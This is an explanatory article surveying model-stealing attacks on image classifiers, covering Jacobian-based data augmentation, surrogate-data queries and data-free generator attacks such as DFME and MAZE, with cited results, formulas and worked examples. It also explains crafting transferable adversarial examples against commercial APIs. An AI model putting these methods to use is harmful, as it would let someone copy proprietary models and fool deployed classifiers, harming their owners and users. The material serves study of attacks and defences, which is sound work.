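# Stealing models with synthetic queries: Jacobian augmentation, GAN generators, and why the queries look unnatural

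## Copying a model through its answers

Model stealing, or model extraction, means copying a machine-learning model without being able to look inside it, only use it. Companies that train a valuable model often keep it on their own servers and charge customers a small fee to send it an input over the internet and receive an answer. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, point out that the interface customers use also exposes the model behind it. The weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the training data stay on the server, but each input and its answer are in effect a labelled training example. Someone who collects enough of them can train a second model to give the same answers.

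The model under attack is the *target model*, and the attacker's copy is the *substitute model*. Papers use many other names for these, and *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) lists eleven for the substitute alone, including knockoff, student and clone. A *query* is one input that the attacker sends to the target model. In the usual threat model, the attacker can send any input and read the answer but doesn't know the target's weights, internal design or training data. The attacker can still see, for example, that a service takes photographs and returns one of ten categories, and can choose a kind of network that suits photographs.

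The *query budget* is the number of queries the attacker can make. It is limited by price and by the risk of detection, since a very large number of queries is easy to notice. When Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues examined commercial services in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Amazon charged $0.0001 per prediction, and Google had a minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 predictions for models that their owners offered to other users.

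Answers come in two forms. A *soft label* gives a probability for every class, for example 0.81 for "cat", 0.15 for "dog" and less for the rest. A *hard label* names only the top class, "cat". Soft labels are more useful to an attacker because they also show how close the other classes came. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) reviewed 44 papers on stealing image classifiers in *Attackers Can Do Better*, and soft labels produced a better copy in every paper that compared the two forms.

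### Two goals and three measures

Some attackers copy a model to avoid paying fees for it or to sell a rival service. Others want the copy only to attack the target model. An *adversarial example* is an input with a small alteration, often too small for a person to see, that makes a model give a wrong answer. For example, an altered stop sign might be classified as a yield sign by a car's model. Calculating the right alteration normally requires access to the model's internals. An attacker without that access can train a copy as a substitute, calculate the alteration on it, and send the altered input to the target model, hoping it makes the same mistake.

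Adversarial examples made on a substitute model often fool the original model too. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) trained a substitute for a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, using only the hard labels it returned. The MetaMind model misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples they made on the substitute. This effect is called *transferability*, and it is usually measured by the percentage of examples that also fool the original model.

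A usable copy calls for other measures. Write $f$ for the target model, $\hat f$ for the substitute, and $(x_i, y_i)$ for $n$ test inputs with their true classes. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\hat f(x_i) = y_i], \qquad \text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\hat f(x_i) = f(x_i)],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Accuracy compares the copy with the truth, and agreement (many papers write "fidelity") compares it with the target model, mistakes included.

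A substitute model's accuracy can differ from its agreement with the target. In one experiment, Oliynyk and colleagues attacked a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. The target classified 93.61% of the test images correctly. The substitute, trained on the target's hard labels for 45,000 images from the original dataset, did better at 96.67%, probably because it started from weights already trained on a much larger image collection. It agreed with the target on 93.50% of the test images. The target's correct answers were much easier to copy than its errors. The substitute gave the same answer on 98.44% of the images the target had classified correctly, but on only 21.13% of those the target had got wrong.

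A substitute used only to craft adversarial examples can be fairly crude. Tramèr and colleagues report that Papernot's group aimed for about 80% agreement with the target model, and *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on defences, notes that copies made for this purpose are much less accurate than copies made for use. Such a substitute has to roughly match the target's *decision boundary*, the surface in the space of possible inputs where the top class changes.

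### Gradients, Jacobians and GANs

The *gradient* of a function with many inputs is the list of its slopes, one for each input. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. The gradient of a classifier's "cat" score therefore has 3,072 entries, each giving how fast the score changes as one colour value increases. Moving every value a little in the direction of its slope raises the score quickly, and many methods for making adversarial examples use this.

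A classifier outputs one score per class. The *Jacobian* is the table of these scores' gradients, with one row per class. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $\partial F_i / \partial x_j$, the slope of score $i$ with respect to input value $j$. An attacker can compute the substitute's Jacobian exactly because the substitute is on the attacker's own machine. For the target model, the attacker sees only the outputs and has to estimate any slope from them.

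A *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, is a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into outputs such as images. The discriminator learns to tell these images from real ones, while the generator learns to make images that the discriminator mistakes for real. If training goes well, the generator produces images much like those in the training set. An ordinary GAN therefore needs real images to train on. Some stealing attacks still train networks against each other but use no real images. They reward the generator for finding inputs on which the target and the substitute disagree.

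### When random queries are enough

For simple models, the choice of queries hardly matters. Logistic regression, which makes yes-or-no predictions, multiplies each of $d$ input values by a weight, adds a constant, and converts the sum to a probability: $f(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + \beta)$ with $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. An attacker who receives the probability can reverse this conversion, so each answer gives a linear equation in the $d+1$ unknowns $w$ and $\beta$, and $d+1$ random queries are enough to recover the model. Tramèr and colleagues did this with 41 queries on average and never more than 113. For a small neural network with 2,225 unknowns, they had to fit the equations approximately. With 11,125 random queries, their copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of test data.

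With hard labels the equations disappear, and the attacker has to train a substitute on the answers. The same paper compared three ways of choosing the inputs:

- uniform queries, which are random points from the whole input space;
- line search, which narrows in on points where the target's answer flips and so finds its decision boundary;
- adaptive retraining, which trains a substitute, queries the points about which that substitute is least certain, and repeats.

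On two-class linear models, adaptive retraining worked best when queries were few, and it matched the target on over 99% of test inputs after 827 queries on average. On neural networks, line search and adaptive retraining did little better than uniform queries, and reaching 99.16% agreement took 108,200 queries per model.

Those networks were tiny. The budget was 100 queries per weight, which implies about 1,100 weights per network, and the inputs were mostly rows of tables with around a hundred columns at most. ResNet-34, a common image classifier, has about 21 million weights, so copying it at the same ratio would take more than two billion queries. The copy might still be poor. Papernot and colleagues queried an image classifier with random noise and found that their substitutes could not learn from the answers. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, tried the approach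 of the 2016 paper on larger image models and got copies no better than chance.

Realistic images occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) estimated that a random input has a 0.00001% chance of falling in the region of data resembling CIFAR-10.

### The surrogate-data experiment

In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) tested how close the queries have to be to the target's own training data. They trained one target model on CIFAR-10 and another on SVHN, where the task is to name the digit in photographs of house numbers. Then they copied each target several times, each time with a different *surrogate dataset*, which is real data from another source that stands in for the target's training data. They allowed at most 50,000 distinct queries, used soft labels, and tried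 a range of training settings. As a control, they also queried both models with pure random noise.

| Source of the queries | Accuracy of the copy, CIFAR-10 target (95.5%) | Accuracy of the copy, SVHN target (96.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| The target's own dataset | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 other classes) | 93.5% | not tested |
| CIFAR-10 | (own dataset) | 96.0% |
| SVHN | 66.6% | (own dataset) |
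| MNIST (handwritten digits in grey) | 37.2% | 89.5% |
| Random noise | 10.0% | 84.1% |

CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 come from the same larger collection of photographs, and a copy of the CIFAR-10 model made with CIFAR-100 is only two points less accurate than the original. The gap is almost 29 points with house numbers and 58 with handwritten digits. A copy made with noise scores 10.0%, the same as guessing among ten classes. The SVHN target also has ten classes, but a copy of it made with noise alone classifies over 84% of house numbers correctly.

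Truong's group concluded that how easily an attacker can copy a model depends largely on how difficult the model's task is, and that the queries' similarity to the training data is critical only when the task is hard. They hypothesize that telling digits apart is simple enough for a network to learn the necessary features even from the target's answers to noise. This seems right, but the experiment used only two targets, so it cannot separate difficulty from other differences between the datasets.

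In the SVHN column, CIFAR-10 queries produced a better copy than MNIST queries, 96.0% against 89.5%, even though MNIST consists of digits, like SVHN, and CIFAR-10 contains none. Similarity to the target's training data is therefore not just a matter of showing the same things. Varied colour photographs apparently exercise the target model more fully than plain grey strokes do. Oliynyk and colleagues later found that attackers copying CIFAR-10 models also did better with data more complex than the original training set than with simpler data. Success against SVHN alone is weak evidence for a method, because querying with noise already achieves most of the same result.

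Shafran and colleagues give a toy example that helps explain why irrelevant queries sometimes work. A classifier takes two input values, its decision boundary is a straight line through the origin, and the attacker wants to copy only the middle stretch of that line. Two queries can determine the line, and they can just as well lie outside the middle stretch, because the same line runs through both regions. If the boundary instead bends outside the middle, an attacker who does not know where the relevant stretch begins has to find five numbers instead of one and needs at least six queries. Two more bends on each side raise this to nine numbers and ten queries. Queries that are *out-of-distribution* (unlike the data that the target model was trained on or normally receives) are useful only to the extent that the model's behaviour there is tied to its behaviour on real data. This tie is evidently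 strong for the SVHN target, even in noise, but too weak for the CIFAR-10 target for noise to be of any use.

### Where the queries come from

An attacker who has plenty of suitable images can send those as queries, as *Knockoff Nets* does. Orekondy and colleagues trained four target models, one each for 256 kinds of everyday object, 200 bird species, 67 kinds of indoor scene and five grades of diabetic eye disease. They queried these with photographs from two public collections, ImageNet (1.2 million images) and part of OpenImages (550,000). The collections overlapped with the targets' classes only by accident, by 42% to 44% for the everyday objects, 1% or less for the birds and not at all for the eye disease. They report that the copies still performed well, and they made a reasonable copy of a popular commercial image-analysis service for as little as $30.

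Their simplest strategy draws images at random, which can waste queries, for instance by sending many dogs to a classifier of birds. An adaptive strategy sorts the surrogate images into a tree of categories and learns which categories to draw from. It favours images on which the target model is confident, images that spread the answers over many classes, and images that the copy still gets wrong. This helped in certain settings. The attack remains a standard test case, and *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses it.

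One reservation about *Knockoff Nets* is that both the targets and the copies started from weights already trained on ImageNet, so they had much in common before the first query. According to Oliynyk and colleagues, later work by Atli and others found the attack less effective against target models trained from scratch. In experiments by Shafran and colleagues, access to data from the target's own distribution mattered more than how cleverly the queries were chosen, and an attacker with such data used the target model for little more than labelling it.

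Suitable data may be scarce, however, and the most valuable models are often trained on data that others can't easily collect. An attacker with only a few real examples, or *seed samples*, can use an algorithm to expand them into many *synthetic queries*, which are artificially generated inputs. Papernot and colleagues did this by shifting known images in directions computed from the substitute's Jacobian. An attacker with no examples can train a generator to produce every query, but this approach needs far more queries.

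Shafran and colleagues compared the cost of these attacks with the cost of labelling data by hand. Paying people to label all of CIFAR-10 costs roughly $2,400. A generator attack of the kind in *Data-Free Model Extraction* uses 20 million queries, so it is cheaper than hand labelling only if the provider charges less than $0.00012 per answer. Amazon's 2016 price would have been just under that limit, and Google's minimum price would have brought the total to $10,000. An attacker with 3,000 real images from the right distribution could pay up to $0.80 per answer before the attack cost more than hand labelling.

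Ready-made image generators have since narrowed the gap. Oliynyk and colleagues compared three image sources against three CIFAR-10 target models, using 45,000 queries for each source and only hard labels. Images from CIFAR-10 itself gave 92% to 95% agreement with the targets, and images from CINIC-10, a harder dataset for the same task, gave 88% to 92%. Images from the generator Stable Diffusion gave 74% to 79%, with a small fraction of 20 million queries. They call this attack data-free because the attacker holds no real images, though Stable Diffusion was trained on an enormous number of them.

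The attackers in that experiment would also have overestimated their success. After 1,000 queries, the substitutes scored above 93% on synthetic images the attackers had held back for checking, but about 66% on real ones.

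## Jacobian-based data augmentation

Papernot and colleagues expanded a few seed samples into thousands of queries with a method they called *Jacobian-based data augmentation* (JBDA). They reasoned that a learner needs more examples where a model's output changes quickly, so the attacker should send more queries there. The attacker uses the substitute's slopes as a rough guide to the target's.

Papernot's group designed the method to trace the target's decision boundary with few queries, and they state that maximizing the substitute's accuracy was not their goal.

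### The algorithm

The attacker collects a small set of seed samples, $S_0$, such as ten images of each digit, and picks a kind of network that suits the task. Each round then has four steps:

1. Send every point that has no label yet to the target model, and record the class it returns.
2. Train the substitute from scratch on all the labelled points.
3. For each point, compute the row of the substitute's Jacobian for the class that the target returned, and keep only the sign of each entry, +1 or −1.
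4. Multiply these signs by a small step size $\lambda$ and add them to the point. Keep both the old point and the new one.

In symbols, with $F$ for the substitute, $O(x)$ for the target's hard label and $\rho$ for the number of rounds so far,

$$S_{\rho+1} = \{\,x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sgn}(J_F(x)[O(x)]) : x \in S_\rho\,\} \cup S_\rho .$$

The formula uses only the sign of each derivative, not its size, so every pixel changes by the same amount. Papernot's group mostly used $\lambda = 0.1$, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Each new point therefore lies at a nearly fixed distance from its parent, which is one of the patterns a defender can look for.

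### One step by hand

Suppose each input $x$ has two values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, between 0 and 1, and there are two classes, A and B. After its first round of training, the substitute gives class A the probability $F_A(x) = \sigma(2x_1 - x_2)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The substitute's decision boundary is the line $x_2 = 2x_1$, where each class has a probability of 50%.

Take a seed at (0.6, 0.4) that the target has labelled A. The substitute gives A a probability of $\sigma(0.8) \approx 0.69$. The slopes of this probability are

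$$F_A(1-F_A)\cdot(2, -1) \approx 0.214 \cdot (2,-1) \approx (0.43, -0.21),$$

and their signs are (+1, −1). With $\lambda = 0.1$ the new point is (0.7, 0.3), where the substitute gives A a probability of about 0.75.

The attacker now sends (0.7, 0.3) to the target. If the target returns A, the substitute was correct at that point. If it returns B, the substitute was wrong at a point where it gave A three times the probability of B, and the next round of training can correct the error.

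### Two opposite steps with the same name

Several later papers write the step differently. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020), in *MAZE*, and *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) all use the gradient of the substitute's *loss*, the error that training tries to reduce:

$$x' = x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(F(x), c)),$$

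where $c$ is the target's label. For classifiers the usual loss is $L = -\ln F_c$, and its gradient is $-\nabla F_c / F_c$. Since $F_c$ is positive, every sign flips, and the two formulas move the point in exactly opposite directions. In the example, the loss step leads from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.5), where the probability of A falls to about 0.62.

The original step raises the score of the point's own class, so it usually moves the point deeper into the region that the substitute assigns to that class. Querying the target there tests whether its region for the class extends as far. The loss step uses the same calculation as the *fast gradient sign method*, a standard way to make adversarial examples. It moves the point towards the boundary, so the query tests where the boundary lies.

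The loss step looks like the more direct way to trace a boundary. But Juuti's and Kariyappa's groups both attribute it to Papernot's group, while *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) keeps the original formula. Results for "JBDA" in different papers may therefore come from different attacks.

### Counting the queries

Each round doubles the set, and each point needs one query, so $n$ seeds lead to $n \cdot 2^\rho$ queries after $\rho$ rounds. With 100 seeds, six rounds take $100 \times 2^6 = 6{,}400$ queries, of which 6,300 are synthetic. All 6,400 would have cost 64 cents at Amazon's 2016 price. Ten rounds take 102,400 queries, and fourteen take more than 1.6 million.

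Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, slowed this growth with *reservoir sampling*, a way of drawing a fixed number of items at random from a list of any length. The first $\sigma$ rounds run as before. In every later round the attacker draws $\kappa$ points from the set and moves only those, which brings the total to

$$n \cdot 2^\sigma + \kappa(\rho - \sigma).$$

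With 100 seeds, $\sigma = 3$, $\kappa = 400$ and ten rounds, the attacker makes $800 + 2{,}800 = 3{,}600$ queries instead of 102,400. All points in the set have the same chance of selection, $\kappa/|S|$. It is one half in the first of these rounds, when the set has 800 points, and one third in the next. (The paper prints the chance as $1/|S|$, which would be right only for a single draw.)

### Reversing the step

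Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so repeated steps in one direction eventually stop changing a pixel. With a step of 0.1, a pixel at 0.95 would move to 1.05, so the attacker clips it to 1.0, and another step in the same direction leaves it there. Digit images consist mostly of pure black and near-white pixels, so many values start at or near a limit. Clipping can therefore reduce the number of pixels in which a query differs from its parent, so the query explores less of the input space.

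Papernot's group therefore reversed the step after every $\tau$ rounds:

$$\lambda_\rho = \lambda \cdot (-1)^{\lfloor \rho/\tau \rfloor}.$$

With $\tau = 3$, the points move forwards for three rounds, backwards for three, then forwards again. The backward steps can bring a pixel stuck at 1.0 back to 0.9. The group offers clipping only as a possible explanation of why alternating helped. The sign flip described above may be another. A reversed class-score step is a loss step, so an attacker who alternates explores both the inside of each region and its boundary.

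Papernot and colleagues tested both changes on five kinds of digit classifier, starting from 100 seeds and using a neural network as the substitute. The targets were a neural network, logistic regression, a nearest-neighbour classifier (which takes a vote among the most similar training examples), a support vector machine (which separates classes with the widest margin it can find), and a decision tree (which applies a chain of yes-or-no tests). The table shows the substitute's agreement with each target after nine rounds.

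| Target | Fixed step | Alternating step | Alternating step with reservoir sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 78.01% | 89.28% | 82.90% |
| Logistic regression | 82.17% | 89.16% | 83.33% |
| Nearest neighbours | 81.83% | 85.67% | 82.46% |
| Support vector machine | 79.68% | 83.79% | 77.22% |
| Decision tree | 62.75% | 61.10% | 48.62% |

Alternating the step improved the copy of every target except the decision tree. Reservoir sampling then cut the number of queries from 51,200 to 3,200 (by the formulas above), but lost more than half of the improvement. The copies of the support vector machine and the decision tree ended up worse than with the plain method. Papernot's group suggests that the tree was hard to copy because it has no gradients. This doesn't fully explain the difficulty, because the attack never uses the target's gradients.

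### The MetaMind experiment

Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on a classifier they owned but whose design and weights they couldn't see. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits to MetaMind, which trained the classifier automatically in 36 hours and reported an accuracy of 94.97%.

The attack started from two different sets of seeds. One had 150 images from MNIST's test set, which the target had not trained on. The other had 100 digits, ten of each, handwritten on a laptop trackpad to rule out the possibility that the attack worked only because the seeds resembled the training data. Both runs used six rounds and a step of 0.1. The handwritten set led to 6,400 queries. At the same number of queries per seed, the MNIST set would have needed 9,600.

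| Seeds | Substitute's accuracy before any augmentation | After four rounds | After six rounds | Adversarial examples that fooled MetaMind's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 MNIST images | 24.86% | 80.36% | 81.20% | 84.24% |
| 100 handwritten digits | 18.70% | 40.64% | 67.00% | 78.72% |

The researchers made the adversarial examples by applying the fast gradient sign method to 10,000 MNIST test images on each substitute, changing each pixel by up to 0.3. This is a large change, though people can still read the digits. Transfer depended heavily on the size of the change. Against a target that the researchers trained themselves, 85.22% of examples transferred with a change of 0.5 but only 22.35% with 0.25. The success rates also include images that the target would have misclassified unaltered, probably about 5%.

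The same attack worked on digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. Adversarial examples made with a logistic regression substitute, trained using only 800 queries, fooled Amazon's model 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94% of the time. Amazon's model was also a logistic regression, which probably made it easier to attack.

### Why a mediocre copy was enough

The substitute made from handwritten digits got a third of the test images wrong, yet its adversarial examples worked almost as well as those from the more accurate substitute. The fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of the substitute's gradient at each pixel. If these signs match the target's for most of the pixels that matter, the same alteration pushes both models towards a mistake, even if they disagree about many unaltered images.

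Papernot's group compared the signs of the substitute's Jacobian with those of a target whose Jacobian they could compute. In the centre of the image, where the digit is, the signs matched more often than the roughly 50% expected by chance, and the match improved as the attack went on.

They also attacked a classifier for GTSRB, a dataset of photographs of 43 kinds of German traffic sign. Substitutes that started with 1,000 seeds reached 71.42% accuracy, and one that started with 500 reached 60.12%. Adversarial examples from the less accurate substitute transferred at least about as well as those from the others, and they concluded that accuracy and transferability are not strongly correlated.

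This conclusion rests on three substitutes, and another of their experiments suggests the opposite. When they tried nine network designs for the substitute in an attack on a digit classifier, the three least accurate substitutes (69% to 71%) also produced the adversarial examples that transferred least often (43% to 54%). All three lacked the convolutional layers that image networks usually use to detect local patterns, so their design may explain both the low accuracy and the poor transfer. A mediocre substitute can still produce adversarial examples that transfer, but it helps if its design matches the target's. Juuti and colleagues paired targets and substitutes of five different designs, and in 19 of the 20 mismatched pairs, fewer adversarial examples transferred than when the substitute shared the target's design.

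### When new points stop being new

JBDA can waste many of its queries on repeated points. Juuti's group demonstrated this with a small network and made-up data with two input values and three classes. Over six steps, the loss-gradient version produced no new points after the first step.

The hand-worked example shows how this can happen. Loss steps take the seed from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.5), then (0.4, 0.6), then (0.3, 0.7), which is across the substitute's boundary. If the target labels this last point B, the loss gradient reverses, and the next step goes back to (0.4, 0.6). The algorithm also steps from the seed again in every round, landing on (0.5, 0.5) each time unless retraining has changed a sign. If no sign ever changed, six rounds would turn this seed into four distinct points instead of 64. Retraining a network on images does change some signs, so exact repeats should be rarer,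 but the points can still crowd together.

On MNIST, Juuti's group ran the attack from 100 seeds for ten rounds. Agreement with the target on purely random inputs stopped rising at the sixth round, after 6,400 queries, even though the attack made 96,000 more. Kariyappa and colleagues also found that accuracy stopped improving after six rounds.

Juuti's group tried to spread the points out by moving each new one towards a randomly chosen class other than its current one, in the direction that raises the substitute's score for that class. This let them make several new points from each existing point by moving copies in different directions. They made three, so the set grew fourfold each round and reached 102,400 points after five rounds. Their best version also split each step into smaller ones and recalculated the gradient after each, so that different pixels could change by different amounts.

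They compared this with the loss-gradient version of JBDA and with a gradient-free method that randomly shifts an image's colours, or its brightness if it is greyscale. All three attacks used hard labels, ten seeds per class, the same training procedure and more than 100,000 queries. "Chosen-class transfer" is the share of adversarial examples that made the target return one particular wrong class, which is harder than making it return any wrong class.

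| Way of making queries | MNIST agreement | MNIST chosen-class transfer | GTSRB agreement | GTSRB chosen-class transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JBDA with loss gradient | 96.0% | 28.3% | 39.6% | 59.3% |
| Random classes, smaller steps | 96.7% | 32.6% | 50.8% | 76.3% |
| Random colour changes | 88.9% | 6.4% | 63.9% | 9.5% |

(Agreement here is an F-score averaged over the classes, so that rare signs count as much as common ones.)

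Random classes helped only slightly on MNIST, where there was little room for improvement, and much more on GTSRB. The smaller steps were essential on GTSRB, where agreement fell to 26.1% with random classes and a single full step. Random colour changes gave the best copy of the traffic-sign model but by far the worst adversarial examples. Juuti's group think this is because the photographs vary widely in contrast. Gradients were evidently useful for finding adversarial examples, but on this dataset they were not the best way to copy the target's ordinary behaviour.

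Juuti's group report larger gains when comparing their complete attack with the original one. Agreement on GTSRB rose from 16.9% to 47.6% with random classes and to 62.5% with colour changes, and chosen-class transfer rose from 41.1% to 84.8% with random classes. Much of the gain in agreement came from better training. Juuti's group used the seeds to search for good training settings, whereas Papernot's group had used fixed ones. Before any synthetic queries, this search alone raised agreement from 4.8% to 32.0% on GTSRB and from 40.0% to 82.9% on MNIST.

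Extra real images helped far more than synthetic ones. With 50 real images per class and no synthetic queries, Juuti's group reached 93% agreement on MNIST and 47% on GTSRB. On GTSRB, those 2,150 real images did about as well as 430 real images plus roughly 110,000 synthetic queries aimed at random classes.

### Harder images

Kariyappa's group tested JBDA on four image classifiers, using 100 seed examples, six rounds of augmentation and a step size of 0.1. The copies reached 0.13 to 0.69 times the accuracy of their targets.

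| Task | Target's accuracy | JBDA copy | Copy as a share of target | Copy made with random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (grey pictures of clothes) | 91.04% | 62.65% | 0.69 | 37.59% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.26% | 25.11% | 0.27 | 10.00% |
| SVHN | 95.25% | 17.16% | 0.18 | 77.68% |
| GTSRB | 97.43% | 12.80% | 0.13 | 18.61% |

On SVHN and GTSRB, Jacobian-based augmentation worked less well than querying with noise. Kariyappa's group attribute this to the queries being too similar to the seeds, since thousands of slightly altered copies of 100 images still cover only a small part of what the target has learned. Noise is more varied, and it works surprisingly well on SVHN, as Truong's group also found.

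The experiment was a harsh test, though, because GTSRB has 43 classes and 100 seeds provide only two or three images per class. Papernot's group had used 500 to 1,000 seeds on the same dataset and reached 60% to 71% accuracy. These figures were probably too high, because GTSRB contains series of photographs of the same physical sign and, according to Juuti's group, Papernot's group did not keep the signs in its seed images out of the test images. When Juuti's group separated the signs and used ten seeds per class, the original attack reached only 16.9% agreement.

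Researchers still use JBDA as a test case. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) counts it among the attacks that remain feasible with hard labels alone. In *DeepTracer*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used it to test watermarks, hidden behaviours that let an owner recognize a stolen copy. They attacked ten differently watermarked models on each dataset. On CIFAR-10, the targets were 81% to 86% accurate and copies trained on hard labels reached 52% to 58%. That is far better than the 25% in Kariyappa's experiment, so a copy's accuracy evidently depends a lot on the target and the settings. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, the targets reached 41% to 59% and the hard-label copies only 10% to 15%. Soft labels roughly doubled the copies' accuracy in most of the CIFAR-100 attacks.

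Yang's group ran the *Knockoff Nets* attack, which uses surrogate images as queries, on the same models. With hard labels, it produced better copies than JBDA for all ten CIFAR-10 models but worse copies for all ten FashionMNIST models. JBDA, which alters a few seed images, can therefore be the better choice when the images are simple and the available surrogate data don't suit the task.

An attacker who already has plenty of suitable images gains little from JBDA. *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (2018) compared several kinds of query, and real samples gave a more accurate copy than samples expanded with Jacobian steps. More recently, Oliynyk and colleagues added a related form of adversarial augmentation to attacks that used Stable Diffusion images. It did not consistently help, changing the substitutes' scores by between about −3.8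 and +3.0 percentage points.

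## Generators trained to find disagreement

JBDA can only make variations on images the attacker already has. In *data-free extraction*, an attacker with no images trains a generator and sends its output to the target model. Two groups described versions of this in 2020, MAZE by Kariyappa and colleagues and DFME (data-free model extraction) by Truong and colleagues.

MAZE and DFME both adapt a technique from *knowledge distillation*, in which the owner of a large "teacher" model trains a smaller "student" to match it. Sometimes the owner must do this without the original training data, and earlier researchers had shown that a generator could supply the student's training images instead. But an attacker can't look inside the target model the way an owner can look inside the teacher, and both attacks use many of their queries to work around this.

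### The disagreement objective

The attacker's generator has no real images to imitate, unlike the generator of an ordinary GAN. The target and the substitute together replace the discriminator, and the generator scores higher the more their outputs differ. The attacker then trains the substitute on the same kind of images, which removes the difference, so the generator must produce images that expose new differences.

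With $f$ for the target, $\hat f$ for the substitute and $G$ for the generator, the *disagreement objective* is

$$\min_{\hat f}\;\max_{G}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal N(0,I)}\big[\,L\big(f(G(z)),\,\hat f(G(z))\big)\big].$$

Here $z$ is a list of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, $G(z)$ is the image the generator makes from it, $L$ measures how far apart two answers are, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many draws of $z$. Training adjusts the generator's weights to raise this average and the substitute's weights to lower it.

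The objective favours disagreement because the substitute learns almost nothing from an image on which the two models already agree. It does not reward realism. Truong's group looked at four images from late in an attack on a CIFAR-10 model and saw no similarity to the training photographs. They describe the generator as chasing a moving target, since the most useful images change whenever the substitute does.

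### One training cycle

DFME works with batches of 256 images. Each cycle has two phases:

1. The attacker generates one batch and queries the target with every image and with a slightly shifted copy of it. The differences between the answers give a rough idea of how to change each image to increase the disagreement. The attacker adjusts the generator's weights accordingly.
2. The attacker generates a fresh batch, queries the target, and trains the substitute to match the answers. This happens five times, while the generator stays fixed.

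One cycle takes 7 × 256 = 1,792 queries, so a budget of 20 million allows about 11,000 cycles. More generator steps per cycle would produce harder images sooner, but would waste queries if the substitute was then trained on too few of those images.

MAZE has the same two phases, but it uses ten shifted copies of each image instead of one and a different measure of disagreement. It adds a third phase called *experience replay*, in which the attacker stores the images that trained the substitute, together with the target's outputs, and trains the substitute again on random selections of them. This requires no further queries, and it helps because the generator's output keeps changing, so a substitute trained only on the newest images can lose what it learned from older ones.

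The substitute can be smaller than the target. In the DFME experiments the target was a ResNet-34 and the substitute a ResNet-18.

### Finding slopes through a closed model

To improve the generator, the attacker needs the gradient of the disagreement with respect to the generator's weights. The usual way to compute gradients is *backpropagation*, which works backwards from the loss through every step of the calculation. Here the generator's weights determine the image, which determines both models' answers, which determine the loss. Backpropagation can pass through the substitute but not through the target. Training the substitute doesn't have this problem, because the target's answers don't depend on the substitute's weights and can serve as fixed labels.

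MAZE and DFME replace the missing gradient with a *zeroth-order gradient estimate*. The attacker shifts an input slightly, queries the target again, and measures how much the loss has changed. In principle the attacker could shift the generator's weights this way and watch the effect. But a generator can have millions of weights, and the number of queries needed for a usable estimate grows with the number of values. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072. Kariyappa's group therefore split the gradient in two with the chain rule:

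$$\nabla_\theta L = \Big(\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_x L,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the generator's weights and $x = G(z)$ for the image. The first factor describes how the image changes with the weights, and the attacker computes it exactly by backpropagation through the generator. Only the second factor, the effect of the image on the loss, requires queries.

In DFME, Truong's group apply the shifts before the generator's last step, which squeezes every pixel value into the range from −1 to 1. An image shifted after that step could fall just outside the range.

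Both attacks use the method of *forward differences*:

$$\hat\nabla_x L = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\,\frac{L(x+\epsilon u_i)-L(x)}{\epsilon}\,u_i .$$

Each $u_i$ is a random direction of length 1, $m$ is the number of directions, $d$ is the number of values in the image, and $\epsilon$ is a small step, 0.001 in both papers. The fraction is the slope in direction $u_i$, and multiplying it by $u_i$ turns it into a vector. The factor $d$ is needed because one random direction captures, on average, only $1/d$ of the gradient.

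### One estimate by hand

Take a simple function of two inputs, $f = 3a + b$, in place of the loss. Its true gradient is (3, 1) everywhere. Suppose the random direction is (0.6, 0.8). A step of length $\epsilon$ in this direction raises $f$ by $(3 \times 0.6 + 0.8)\,\epsilon = 2.6\,\epsilon$, so the measured slope is 2.6. With $d = 2$, the estimate is

$$2 \times 2.6 \times (0.6,\,0.8) = (3.12,\;4.16).$$

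The estimate for $a$ is close, but the one for $b$ is more than four times the true value. Even so, a small step of $t$ times this vector increases $f$ by $(3 \times 3.12 + 4.16)\,t = 13.52\,t$.

For small enough steps, an estimate from one direction never points downhill. If the random direction leads downhill, the measured slope is negative, and multiplying the direction by that slope turns it uphill. For example, the direction (−0.6, −0.8) has a slope of −2.6 and gives the same estimate of (3.12, 4.16).

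Averaging over more directions improves the estimate. The direction (0.8, −0.6) is perpendicular to the first and has a slope of 1.8, which gives an estimate of (2.88, −2.16). The average of the two estimates is exactly (3, 1). Two perpendicular directions are enough here because there are two inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs and would need that many directions, but DFME uses only one.

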